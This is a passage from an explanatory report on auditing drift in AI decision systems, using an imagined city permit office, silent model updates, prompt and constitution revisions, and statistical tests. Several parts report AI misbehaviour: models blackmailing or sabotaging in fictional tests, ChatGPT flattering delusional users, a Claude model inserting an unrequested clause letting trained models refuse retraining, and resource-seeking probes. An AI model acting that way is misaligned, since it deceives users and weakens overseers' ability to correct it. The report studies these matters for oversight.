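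Version numbers in names don't always identify a fixed model. The name "deepseek-v4-flash" first pointed to a preview model, then from July 31, 2026 to the retrained one, and from September 10, temporarily, to the newer V4.1 Flash. Anthropic changed its naming system between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot. An auditor would have to know this to tell from old logs which model was used.

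OpenAI states that "chat-latest" is an alias that it points to different models over time. It did so four times between late June and late November 2026, and the changelog entries list the dates but not how the model's behavior changed. OpenAI recommends other models for products that customers depend on. But in May 2026 it also updated GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, without changing the model's name.

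Repairs can have the same effect. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at interpreting images. It kept the names and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. If the permit office had used either model to read route maps, its assessment of the same march might have differed between September 24 and September 26, but the log would have shown the same model name on both days. Researchers have measured changes in behavior behind unchanged names, but nobody could detect those changes from a log of names alone.

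Even when a name always refers to the same model, that model may not stay available. After OpenAI shuts down a model, its standard API no longer accepts requests for it. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire its September 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later. Retirement dates can also vary between services. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it for another 143 days. An organizer who challenges a two-year-old refusal may find that the log names the correct model but that neither she nor the city can run it.

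### The *Silent Updates* scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how much of this history outsiders can obtain. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behavior without being publicly disclosed. They examined nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven hosting services that run models from several developers. Their scorecard has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and the link between safety tests and released models, plus four that apply only to hosts.

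One rater answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source, a date and a quotation as evidence for each score, for a total of more than 270 entries. The rater used archived web pages to reconstruct documentation from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not score the providers again. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that they have not tested whether a second rater would reach the same results. When every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples. Those zeros are probably the study's most reliable findings, since one counterexample would have overturned any of them.

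The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what the rater could check. The total is also a rough measure, because a long notice period before retiring a model can earn three points, while disclosing safety-relevant changes earns only one.

All nine providers use model names that include a version or date, but only five document a name that customers can rely on to keep referring to the same snapshot. Two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Eight have a public changelog, and two of them use it to flag safety-relevant changes, such as a shift in what the model refuses. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which exact snapshot the chatbot uses, so a city official who tested the permit rule in a provider's chatbot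 could not assume that the city's own system would treat it the same way.

Abraham and Bucknall also looked for what they call a chain of custody, which links the model that answers a request to the safety report on that exact model and to the policy that governed it. They found no complete chain at any provider.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed test results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which snapshot produced them, although customers can request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released version. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot, although some of the figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Even when a response includes an exact model name, customers have to trust that the weights,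 instructions and filters behind it are the ones the provider tested, because none of the nine providers offered a public way to check. None tied its usage policy to particular versions of a model either.

The cause is not a lack of testing, since seven of the nine publish numerical safety results. Nor do low scores show that companies keep poor records internally. Anthropic's were good enough to trace the Claude Code faults. What the study measures is how much an outsider can check, and that is the position of a city that buys its model from a provider. (Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules on when companies must disclose a change, and criticize contract terms that discourage outside testing.)

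### Versions named by hash

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each model version by a hash, which customers can use to request older versions. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that developers publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix a bug or update software it relies on, because any of these can affect the model's behavior. An auditor who writes down the hash during a test can later check whether the city is using that version. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample.

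Replicate's versioning system has gaps. Customers can call its more than 100 "official models", which Replicate keeps up to date, without specifying a version. Since May 2024, Replicate has allowed models and versions to be deleted, so a hash in an old log may refer to something that no longer exists. A hash also doesn't show what changed, since correcting a spelling mistake in the code and lowering the refusal threshold would each produce a new one.

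Abraham and Bucknall argue that such examples prove the missing records are technically possible, and that companies generally choose not to offer them. This is convincing for numerical precision, which a host can disclose in a few characters. Hashes are less straightforward when a provider keeps its weights secret. The provider could easily publish a hash without exposing the weights, but outsiders could not compute it themselves, so they would have to trust that it belonged to the model in use. Publishing it would still commit the provider, because if a court later obtained the weights file, an expert could check it against the hash published at the time.

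### What the permit office's record would need

To settle a dispute over a refused march, a record would have to cover every layer and connect each change to a person and a reason. None of the 29 questions in *Silent Updates* is about who made or approved a change, so even a perfect score would not require that information.

The table lists the fields that the permit office would need. The counts come from Abraham and Bucknall and refer to public disclosure.

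| Field | Use in a dispute | Supplied today? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot behind each decision | Identifies the model to rerun | Partly: 5 of 9 providers document fixed names |
| Dated history of each alias | Reveals a replaced model | Rarely: 2 of 9 publish even the current mapping |
| Working copy of each snapshot | Makes replay possible | Until retirement, unless the city has the weights |
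| Full system prompt and every edit | Shows added instructions | Yes for the city's own text; no for a vendor's hidden text |
| Filter rules, filter version and any action taken | Separates the filter's effect from the model's | Action: sometimes; rules and version: rarely |
| Retrieved passages, tool list and tool results | Shows what information the model had | Only if the city or its vendor saves them |
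| Model that answered after routing | Reveals a substitution | Partly: Anthropic names it after a refusal |
| Numerical precision and other settings | Allows a close rerun | Rarely: 1 of 7 hosts discloses precision |
| Training examples added in each update | Shows which marches maintainers marked for refusal | No, unless the city controls the fine-tuning |
| Test results for the exact snapshot | Shows how the model behaved before release | Results: often; a link that outsiders can verify: 0 of 9 |
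| Text of the permit rule in force | Identifies authorized changes | Yes, from the city's own archive |
| Author, approver and reason for each change | Traces the change to a person | Reasons: sometimes; names: not in public changelogs |

The city could fill several of these gaps without a provider's help. It could save the complete input and output of every case, use fixed names instead of aliases, and require its own staff to sign each edit to the prompt. But it would have to start on the first day. If nobody saved the police bulletins the system retrieved in March, a perfect copy of the March model would not be enough to repeat the decision.

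## How much does a change to the written rules reveal?

The written part of an AI system's record is easy to compare across versions, unlike the weights. It includes the system prompt and longer documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. How much a changed sentence reveals about a system's decisions depends on how the text gets into the system.

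### Reading the rules and training on them

A model reads its system prompt at run time. If the permit office's maintainers add a sentence at noon, it affects the first application after noon. If they delete it an hour later and nothing else has changed, the old behavior returns.

A behavior document works mainly through training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the constitution a crucial part of the training process and says that Claude models use it to write training data for later models. This data includes material that explains the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Editing the document therefore doesn't change a model already in service, and can affect later models only through the examples that people or models derive from it.

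*Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes one way to derive training examples from Claude's constitution. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user needs advice on a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted and revised the user's message, then wrote an answer under temporary instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. Comparing two versions of the constitution shows changes only to the text this process starts from.

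Anthropic gives Claude far more written guidance, measured by length, through training than through the system prompt. In a blog post, Willison (2026) puts Claude's constitution at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the change was unauthorized and violated its policies.

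Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited Grok's prompt got around an existing review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. The company had blamed an unauthorized edit once before, in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

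This was an easy test of written records. The faulty layer was plain text, and xAI could date the edit almost to the minute and explain it publicly within about two days. Grok's replies were also hard to miss. A new instruction to give due weight to police concerns would be harder to notice, because it would produce only a few more refusals that each looked reasonable.

xAI's description of the edit did not explain why Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. At first xAI did not clarify whether this was related to the edit, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted. The company later attributed it to the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. That may be right, since an instruction can have effects well beyond its subject, but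 nobody could have predicted this effect from xAI's description. To check the explanation, an outsider would have to run the same model with and without the altered text.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a system prompt that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. Comparing the public versions would therefore not have revealed the change. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to automate publication.

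A complete version history would have helped only partly, because the line encourages bluntness and does not mention Jews. A reader who compared versions and saw that the line had been added might have expected ruder answers, but would have had to test the model to find out that the answers could be worse than that.

### Revisions of the Model Spec and the constitution

OpenAI's record of its Model Spec is better. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI states that its public repository archives every released version starting with the second, dated February 12, 2025, so readers can compare the full texts without relying on the company's summaries. This matters because OpenAI does not plan to write a blog post about every update, and its summaries leave things out. The summary for August 18, 2026 describes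 several revisions and then mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits". Even a small edit can change a rule's meaning, as replacing "likely" with "possible" in the permit rule would.

The table shows one revision of each document.

| Document | Date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | September 12, 2025 | "Platform" and "System" rules had equal authority | "Platform" became "Root" and moved above "System"; the order is now Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline |
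| Claude's constitution | January 21, 2026 | A list of principles, dating from 2023 | A document of about 20,000 words that explains Anthropic's intentions and the reasons for them |

Authority levels in the Model Spec determine which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September revision made clear which parts of the document no conversation can override. Anyone can read this change to the hierarchy, but the text does not show whether any model behaved differently on September 13. OpenAI might have been recording what its models already did, or describing what it wanted from the next ones.

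The same release notes suggest that behavior sometimes changes before the written rules do. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. It revised the Model Spec's guidance on mental health on October 27, extending the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. An auditor who relied on the Model Spec alone would have misdated at least part of the change.

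Other changes to a model's behavior never appear in the written rules. The notes list no revision of the Model Spec between December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026, but in that period they list five updates to the tone or style of OpenAI's "Instant" models, one of them made through a system prompt. These updates may all have been consistent with the Model Spec, which leaves room for different styles. Comparing versions of the rules also could not have revealed an accidental change to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI reduced the model's default thinking time on January 10, 2026, it unintentionally lowered the "Extended" setting as well, and it did not restore that setting until February 4.

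Anthropic's change was much larger than OpenAI's. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move from a list of principles to a document that explains them. When a company replaces a text almost entirely, software that compares the two versions marks nearly everything as new, and the reader has to work out what the changes mean. Changes are easier to follow in another Anthropic document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, because the company publishes numbered versions with marked-up comparisons. Three of these versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026.

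The date of the new constitution is also misleading. In late 2025, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality, confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Willison recounts that Anthropic published the full text as the constitution in January. So for some weeks the public was using a model trained on the new document while the old constitution was still the official one.

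Publishing the rules is useful even though they don't determine what a model will do. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Askell argues that people who can read the constitution can tell whether a surprising behavior is intentional or a training mistake. Without the text, a user who objects to an answer can't know whether Anthropic would object to it too. The permit rule helps an organizer in the same way, if its wording is clear enough to show that a refusal was wrong.

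A revision history could also record disagreement, which a comparison of two finished texts does not show. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, asks Anthropic to promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to announce publicly when it overrides either of them. In the Robodebt case, the most useful documents were memos by officials who had objected.

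In the introduction to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always reflect the constitution's ideals and promises to be open about the differences. It also describes the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Some of Anthropic's specialized models do not fully fit the constitution, so a city that bought one would need to ask which parts apply.

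### One text, several readings

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive above 50 kilometers an hour" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard, which leaves more to decide later. An article by the law professor Yuval Shany, excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describes Claude's constitution as mostly standards. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but they generally prefer to rely on the model's judgment.

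The permit office's rule, "refuse only where serious disorder is likely", is also a standard. People who know its exact wording can still disagree about what counts as "serious disorder". One reader might count only violence against people, another might include broken windows, and a third might include a march that blocks the main bridge for three hours. A model trained to apply the rule will end up with some reading, or a mixture of readings, and its training examples strongly influence which.

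Suppose the enforcer's original 2,000 training examples include forty peaceful marches that would have blocked traffic, and the city's lawyer granted all forty. An update leaves the written rule unchanged but adds sixty more such marches, all marked as refusals, each quoting the rule's phrase "serious disorder is likely" as the reason. The dataset has grown by only 3%, but refusals now make up sixty of the hundred examples that bear on whether blocked traffic counts as serious disorder.

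*Teaching Claude Why* provides some evidence that training can substantially change a model's behavior while the written principles stay the same. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The constitution does not directly mention these situations, so a model has to work out how to act from general principles. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of the tests. Further training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also contained careful reasoning about why the model should resist, the rate fell to about 3%.

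In both datasets the model did the right thing every time, so someone who checked only the decisions would have considered the datasets equally good. But the models trained on them behaved very differently from each other in new situations.

The experiment with advice to users is closer still to the permit office's problem. After training on the full set of rewritten answers, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1% of tests. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution, the figure was 19%. The constitution was the same in both cases, so a city that knew only which constitution the developer had used could not have told the two models apart. These are one company's results on its own smaller and older models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also studied ethical conduct, not the meaning of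 a disputed word.

If examples with good explanations change behavior more than bare decisions do, a conscientious maintainer who explains why blocked traffic is "serious disorder" may cause more drift in the enforcer than a careless one who only marks marches as refused. The enforcer might then apply the new reading to vigils and picket lines, which none of the sixty examples mentioned.

A change also might not spread beyond the situations used in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations very similar to their tests, its scores on those tests improved, but its behavior in a broader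 audit did not. An honest correction to the permit enforcer could fail in the same way. If the maintainers added examples of peaceful marches that deserve permits, the enforcer might grant permits for similar marches but continue to refuse them for peaceful strikes.

Asking a model what a rule means would not settle the matter either. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorize the constitution without adopting it. They found it somewhat reassuring that models that recalled the document better also tended to behave better. But in another experiment, further training improved recall without improving answers to open-ended questions about values. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

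A small edit to a prompt can change a model's behavior for reasons that have little to do with the edit's literal meaning. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers attribute this to the different name detaching the model from the character that safety training gave it. A city might well give its AI enforcer another name, and a comparison of prompts would show only one harmless-looking word changed.

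Finally, the new reading may come from a model that helps write the training data. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would train another model to accept correction by humans, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception he had not requested, which allows a model to refuse to carry out a change it finds abhorrent "with its own hands". The training then failed to make the model consent to objectionable retraining, although the same method had worked for other beliefs, and Lundqvist blames the added clause. This is one person's account of one experiment, but it shows how an exception can enter training data without the person in charge writing or requesting it.

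### What the organizer can prove

Suppose the office refuses an organizer a permit for a march, and she obtains the permit rule and the system prompt from launch day and from the day of the refusal. If only the newer prompt contains the sentence about police concerns, she can prove that somebody changed the instructions and exactly how. A reliable history would also give her the date of the change. She can't prove that the sentence caused the refusal unless somebody runs her application with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

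If the texts are identical, she can rule out an edit to those two files, assuming that the system used them, which was not a safe assumption with Grok. The system could still have changed through sixty new training examples, a retrained filter or a different set of retrieved documents. Maintainers who offer an unchanged rule as evidence that nothing has drifted have shown only that the rule wasn't edited.

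The council could make the comparison more informative by writing down more of its interpretation. It could define serious disorder as violence likely to injure people, specify that blocked traffic does not count, and define "likely" as a probability above 50%. Maintainers who preferred a wider reading would then have to edit the text or produce refusals that plainly contradicted it. However, a more detailed rule is also less flexible. Under this definition, the office would have to grant a permit for a peaceful march even if it would close the only road to a hospital.

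The city could also ask for the labeling guide, the instructions for whoever writes and marks the training examples. A maintainer who decides that blocked traffic is serious disorder has to tell the people or models preparing the sixty refusals, usually in writing. The guide is ordinary text, so the city could compare versions of it as easily as versions of the rule. If the maintainers had to submit each new version before training began, the city could catch the wider reading before the enforcer refused any march under it.

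## Can testing notice a slow change in behavior?

If the maintainers won't share their labeling guide or training examples, the city can still test the enforcer by sending it chosen inputs, saving the outputs, and repeating the test after each update. This requires only black-box access, meaning access to a model's outputs but not its weights. Outsiders can now detect that a model has changed with very little testing. Showing that its decisions have moved slightly in one direction takes far more cases, and the number depends on which earlier version the city uses for comparison.

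### Signs that something changed

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor models by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply, and saving the log probabilities. Almost any change to a model's weights shifts these log probabilities a little, even if the change has nothing to do with the letter x.

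Log probabilities also fluctuate when nobody has changed the model, because servers process requests in batches and on different chips. The researchers therefore collect samples from two periods, average each token's log probability within each period, and measure the gap between the averages. They then pool all the samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split produces a gap as large as the real one. If random splits rarely do, something has probably changed.

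In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for asking a hundred algebra questions every hour. Like every other method in the comparison, it struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, trains only a small set of added weights, and changes the model much less per step. That matters for the permit office, whose maintainers might well use LoRA to train on a few thousand old applications.

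Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to be more stable. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, since the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

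The true number of changes may well be higher. The researchers had no way to check their alarms, so they counted only large jumps between one set of 24 hourly samples and the next. They could have missed an endpoint that changed slightly every week.

Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Access can also shrink, as it did in September 2025, when OpenAI began rejecting one-token requests for its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that uses only the text of the reply. The method looks for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its lowest, a model normally returns the same token every time, but at a tie its answer varies between the two. Even a tiny change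 to the weights can break the tie.

They found such prompts for more than three quarters of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, they had checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days against samples saved at the start, and 8 endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one change: the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

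With a tool like this, the city could learn that its enforcer changed on a particular Tuesday and ask why the maintainers' log has no entry for that day. The tool would not show whether the cause was a new chip or a lower threshold for refusals. Chauvin and colleagues see their method as a low-cost first check that shows when to investigate further.

### Different behavior under the same name

Some changes are large enough for a small behavioral test to detect. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and talk to ChatGPT for 20 turns on each of 14 subjects. In October 2025 they compared their results with those from a mid-August run of the same prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 flattered the user, encouraged the delusions or otherwise made things worse about ten times as often as it pushed back or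 suggested getting help. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the API name was the same. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, which makes a fault in the test a less likely explanation.

The name "gpt-5-chat-latest" was an alias, so OpenAI had not promised that the model would stay the same. Facchini's finding is more surprising because the change was behind a dated snapshot. In September 2025, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was asked whether to fund a startup, in prompts that varied only the founder's name and university. A year later, the same snapshot was sent the same 5,400 requests and showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

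Facchini can't say which part of the system was responsible, and in the first round he did not record the model name returned with each response. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but their tracking ended about three months into the year Facchini studied. The 2025 audit also covered three other models, but none was available by the same route a year later.

### How much change to allow

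A city that tests its enforcer regularly will get false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of an unchanged system gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Over twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a test that an auditor can consult after every case without inflating this risk. Each case goes to both the baseline version and the current one, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. For the permit office, a refusal could score 1 and a permit 0. A small neural network, trained on the earlier cases, then bets on how the two scores will differ. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it after each case by

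(1 + *f*(*b*) − *f*(*b′*)) / *e*^ε

Here *b* is the baseline version's score, *b′* is the current version's score, *f* is the function the network has learned, and ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the auditor will accept. The auditor reports a change if the money reaches $20. If behavior has changed by no more than ε, no betting strategy can make the money grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.

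With the tolerance ε set to zero, the researchers compared Llama 3 with copies whose safety training they had partly removed. The test detected even the copies closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. To choose a larger tolerance, the researchers measured how far the original model's scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test still flagged all five models that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, but it flagged none of them at a much larger one.

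Some tolerance makes sense for a city that doesn't want an alarm after every harmless update. But it limits the total drift only if the baseline version stays fixed. If the maintainers adopt each new version as the next baseline, every step can fall within the tolerance while the refusal rate keeps rising. The test also compares the overall pattern of scores, so it would miss an update that led the office to refuse ten more marches and ten fewer vigils.

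### Why single steps escape

Drift could be slower than in the five updates described earlier. The enforcer might refuse 50% of borderline applications at launch and one percentage point more after each update, reaching 70% after twenty updates. The city tests every version on a fresh sample of borderline applications. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

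If the two versions refuse shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of such applications, the number of cases needed per version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the two error rates. For a single step from 50% to 51%, the formula gives about 39,000 cases per version. For the whole rise from 50% to 70%, it gives about 90, and a slightly more exact formula gives 93. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a step one twentieth the size requires about 400 times as many cases.

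No city has 39,000 borderline marches to test. With 1,000 cases per version, its chances would be as follows.

| Updates since launch | Refusal rate | Chance of detecting a difference from the previous version | Chance of detecting a difference from the launch version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 53% | 7% | 27% |
| 5 | 55% | 7% | 61% |
| 7 | 57% | 7% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 99% |

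A city that compares each version only with the one before it misses the change between them about 93% of the time. An alarm would also be weak evidence of drift. Over twenty updates, with fresh samples each time, a drifting enforcer would set off at least one alarm about 79% of the time, but an unchanged enforcer would do so 64% of the time. With the same number of cases per version, a comparison with the launch version first has more than an 80% chance of detecting the drift at the seventh update. By then the office has been too strict for some time, though the drift is only about a third of its eventual size.

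Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, want operators of AI systems to report "update drift" along with costs and failures. Maintainers who measured drift only between consecutive versions could truthfully report twenty negligible changes, even if those changes added up to a large one.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form of the standard statistical setup for monitoring, in which the data follow one pattern up to an unknown date and another afterwards. This doesn't quite fit the permit office, which has twenty such dates, with a tiny change at each. The cumulative sum chart, an older technique from factory quality control, suits this case better because it adds up small deviations from a fixed target until the total is too large to ignore. Chauvin and colleagues mention the chart as a possible improvement to their own method.

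Replacing a model entirely tends to cause bigger steps. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares neighboring generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8 points on average, compared with about 2 expected from chance alone, and nearly half of the changes were declines. The city would need only about 600 cases per version to detect an 8-point step from 50%. Small steps are more likely to accumulate through routine fine-tuning between replacements.

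All of this assumes that the city tests borderline cases. If they make up 5% of applications, a 20-point rise in their refusal rate adds only one point to the overall rate. If the office normally refuses 10% of all applicants, detecting the rise to 11% would take nearly 15,000 applications per version, instead of 93 borderline ones. The most useful test cases are those the launch version would narrowly approve, because a stricter version will refuse them first.

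### Running the same cases again

Comparing versions on fresh samples is inefficient because the applications differ as well as the versions. Replay avoids this problem by running the same old cases through both versions.

Suppose the city replays 1,000 borderline cases, and each version always gives the same answer to the same file. If the approval rate drops by one percentage point from one version to the next, ten marches that got permits under the old version don't get them under the new one. The city can see this without statistics, and an official can read the ten files in an afternoon.

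Real systems are less consistent. If 3% of decisions also flip at random between any two runs, that adds 30 flips, about 15 in each direction, so the city would see 25 new refusals and 15 new permits. Forty coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the result is not significant. With 4,000 cases, the expected split is 100 to 60, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. Even with this noise, replay needs about a tenth as many cases as fresh samples do. The city could reduce the noise further by running each case several times and taking the majority decision.

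In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had five successive versions of Claude Opus, released between February and September 2026, review the same papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, under the same instructions. Each version rated between 22 and 24 papers.

| Version | Share of papers rated above the acceptance line |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
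| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 | 12% |

Opus 5.5 differed from its predecessor by about one paper, so comparing only those two versions would have shown almost no change. Of 22 papers, Opus 5.5 rejected 15 that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. Guo repeated this comparison in a preregistered test on 183 randomly chosen papers. The share accepted fell from 62% to 10%, and again no paper moved from rejection to acceptance.

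A conference that upgraded to each of these models without changing its instructions would have ended up with a far harsher reviewer, although Anthropic had announced each one as new. Even when Guo's prompt gave the acceptance rate as about 30%, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A permit rule that defined "likely" as a probability above 50% might be applied just as inconsistently from one model to the next.

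Guo also ran some versions twice to measure random variation. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each moved one paper across the line on the second run, but Gemini 3.8 Flash moved five of 24. The 3% in the permit example may therefore be too low for some models, especially since borderline cases are the most likely to flip.

Another weakness of old cases is that a newer model may already know how they ended. Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of 60 papers that the previous year's conference had decided on, by title alone. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it said it recognized, when its usual rates predicted about five. If the permit office's maintainers train each version on the previous year's decisions, replaying those decisions may partly test the model's memory. The enforcer could reproduce the old permits and still refuse similar marches next month. To avoid this, the city would have to keep some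 cases hidden from the maintainers.

If the provider retires the launch version, the city can still compare new versions with any answers it saved. But it can no longer find out how the launch version would have decided a case that arrived later.

### A drift that reasoning hid

A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does the equivalent for behavioral tests, using two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

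One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would turn down resources or influence beyond what its task required. Kaplan produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each result with that of a model trained only on the correct answers, because any fine-tuning can change behavior somewhat.

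For the null test, each version answered every question twice. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points. In 2 of 40 comparisons, the difference looked statistically significant, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. The permit figures use the same rule (2.8 squared is about 7.85). The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, both of which gave more varied answers. Halving these figures would have required four times as many questions. Rewording the same questions helps much less, because answers to different wordings of a question tend to agree. The city would likewise gain little by rewriting one application six times.

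Kaplan found two other ways to misread a result. The same unmodified model scored up to 3 points differently on different servers, so a city that ran its launch version and its current version on different machines could mistake that gap for drift, or the gap could hide a real change from three updates of one point each. An average can also hide a large change in one kind of behavior. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

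The main result is about reasoning. The table compares each model with the version trained only on correct advice, and shows the change, in points, in its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest. Kaplan did not train Llama at the two lowest doses.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
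| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

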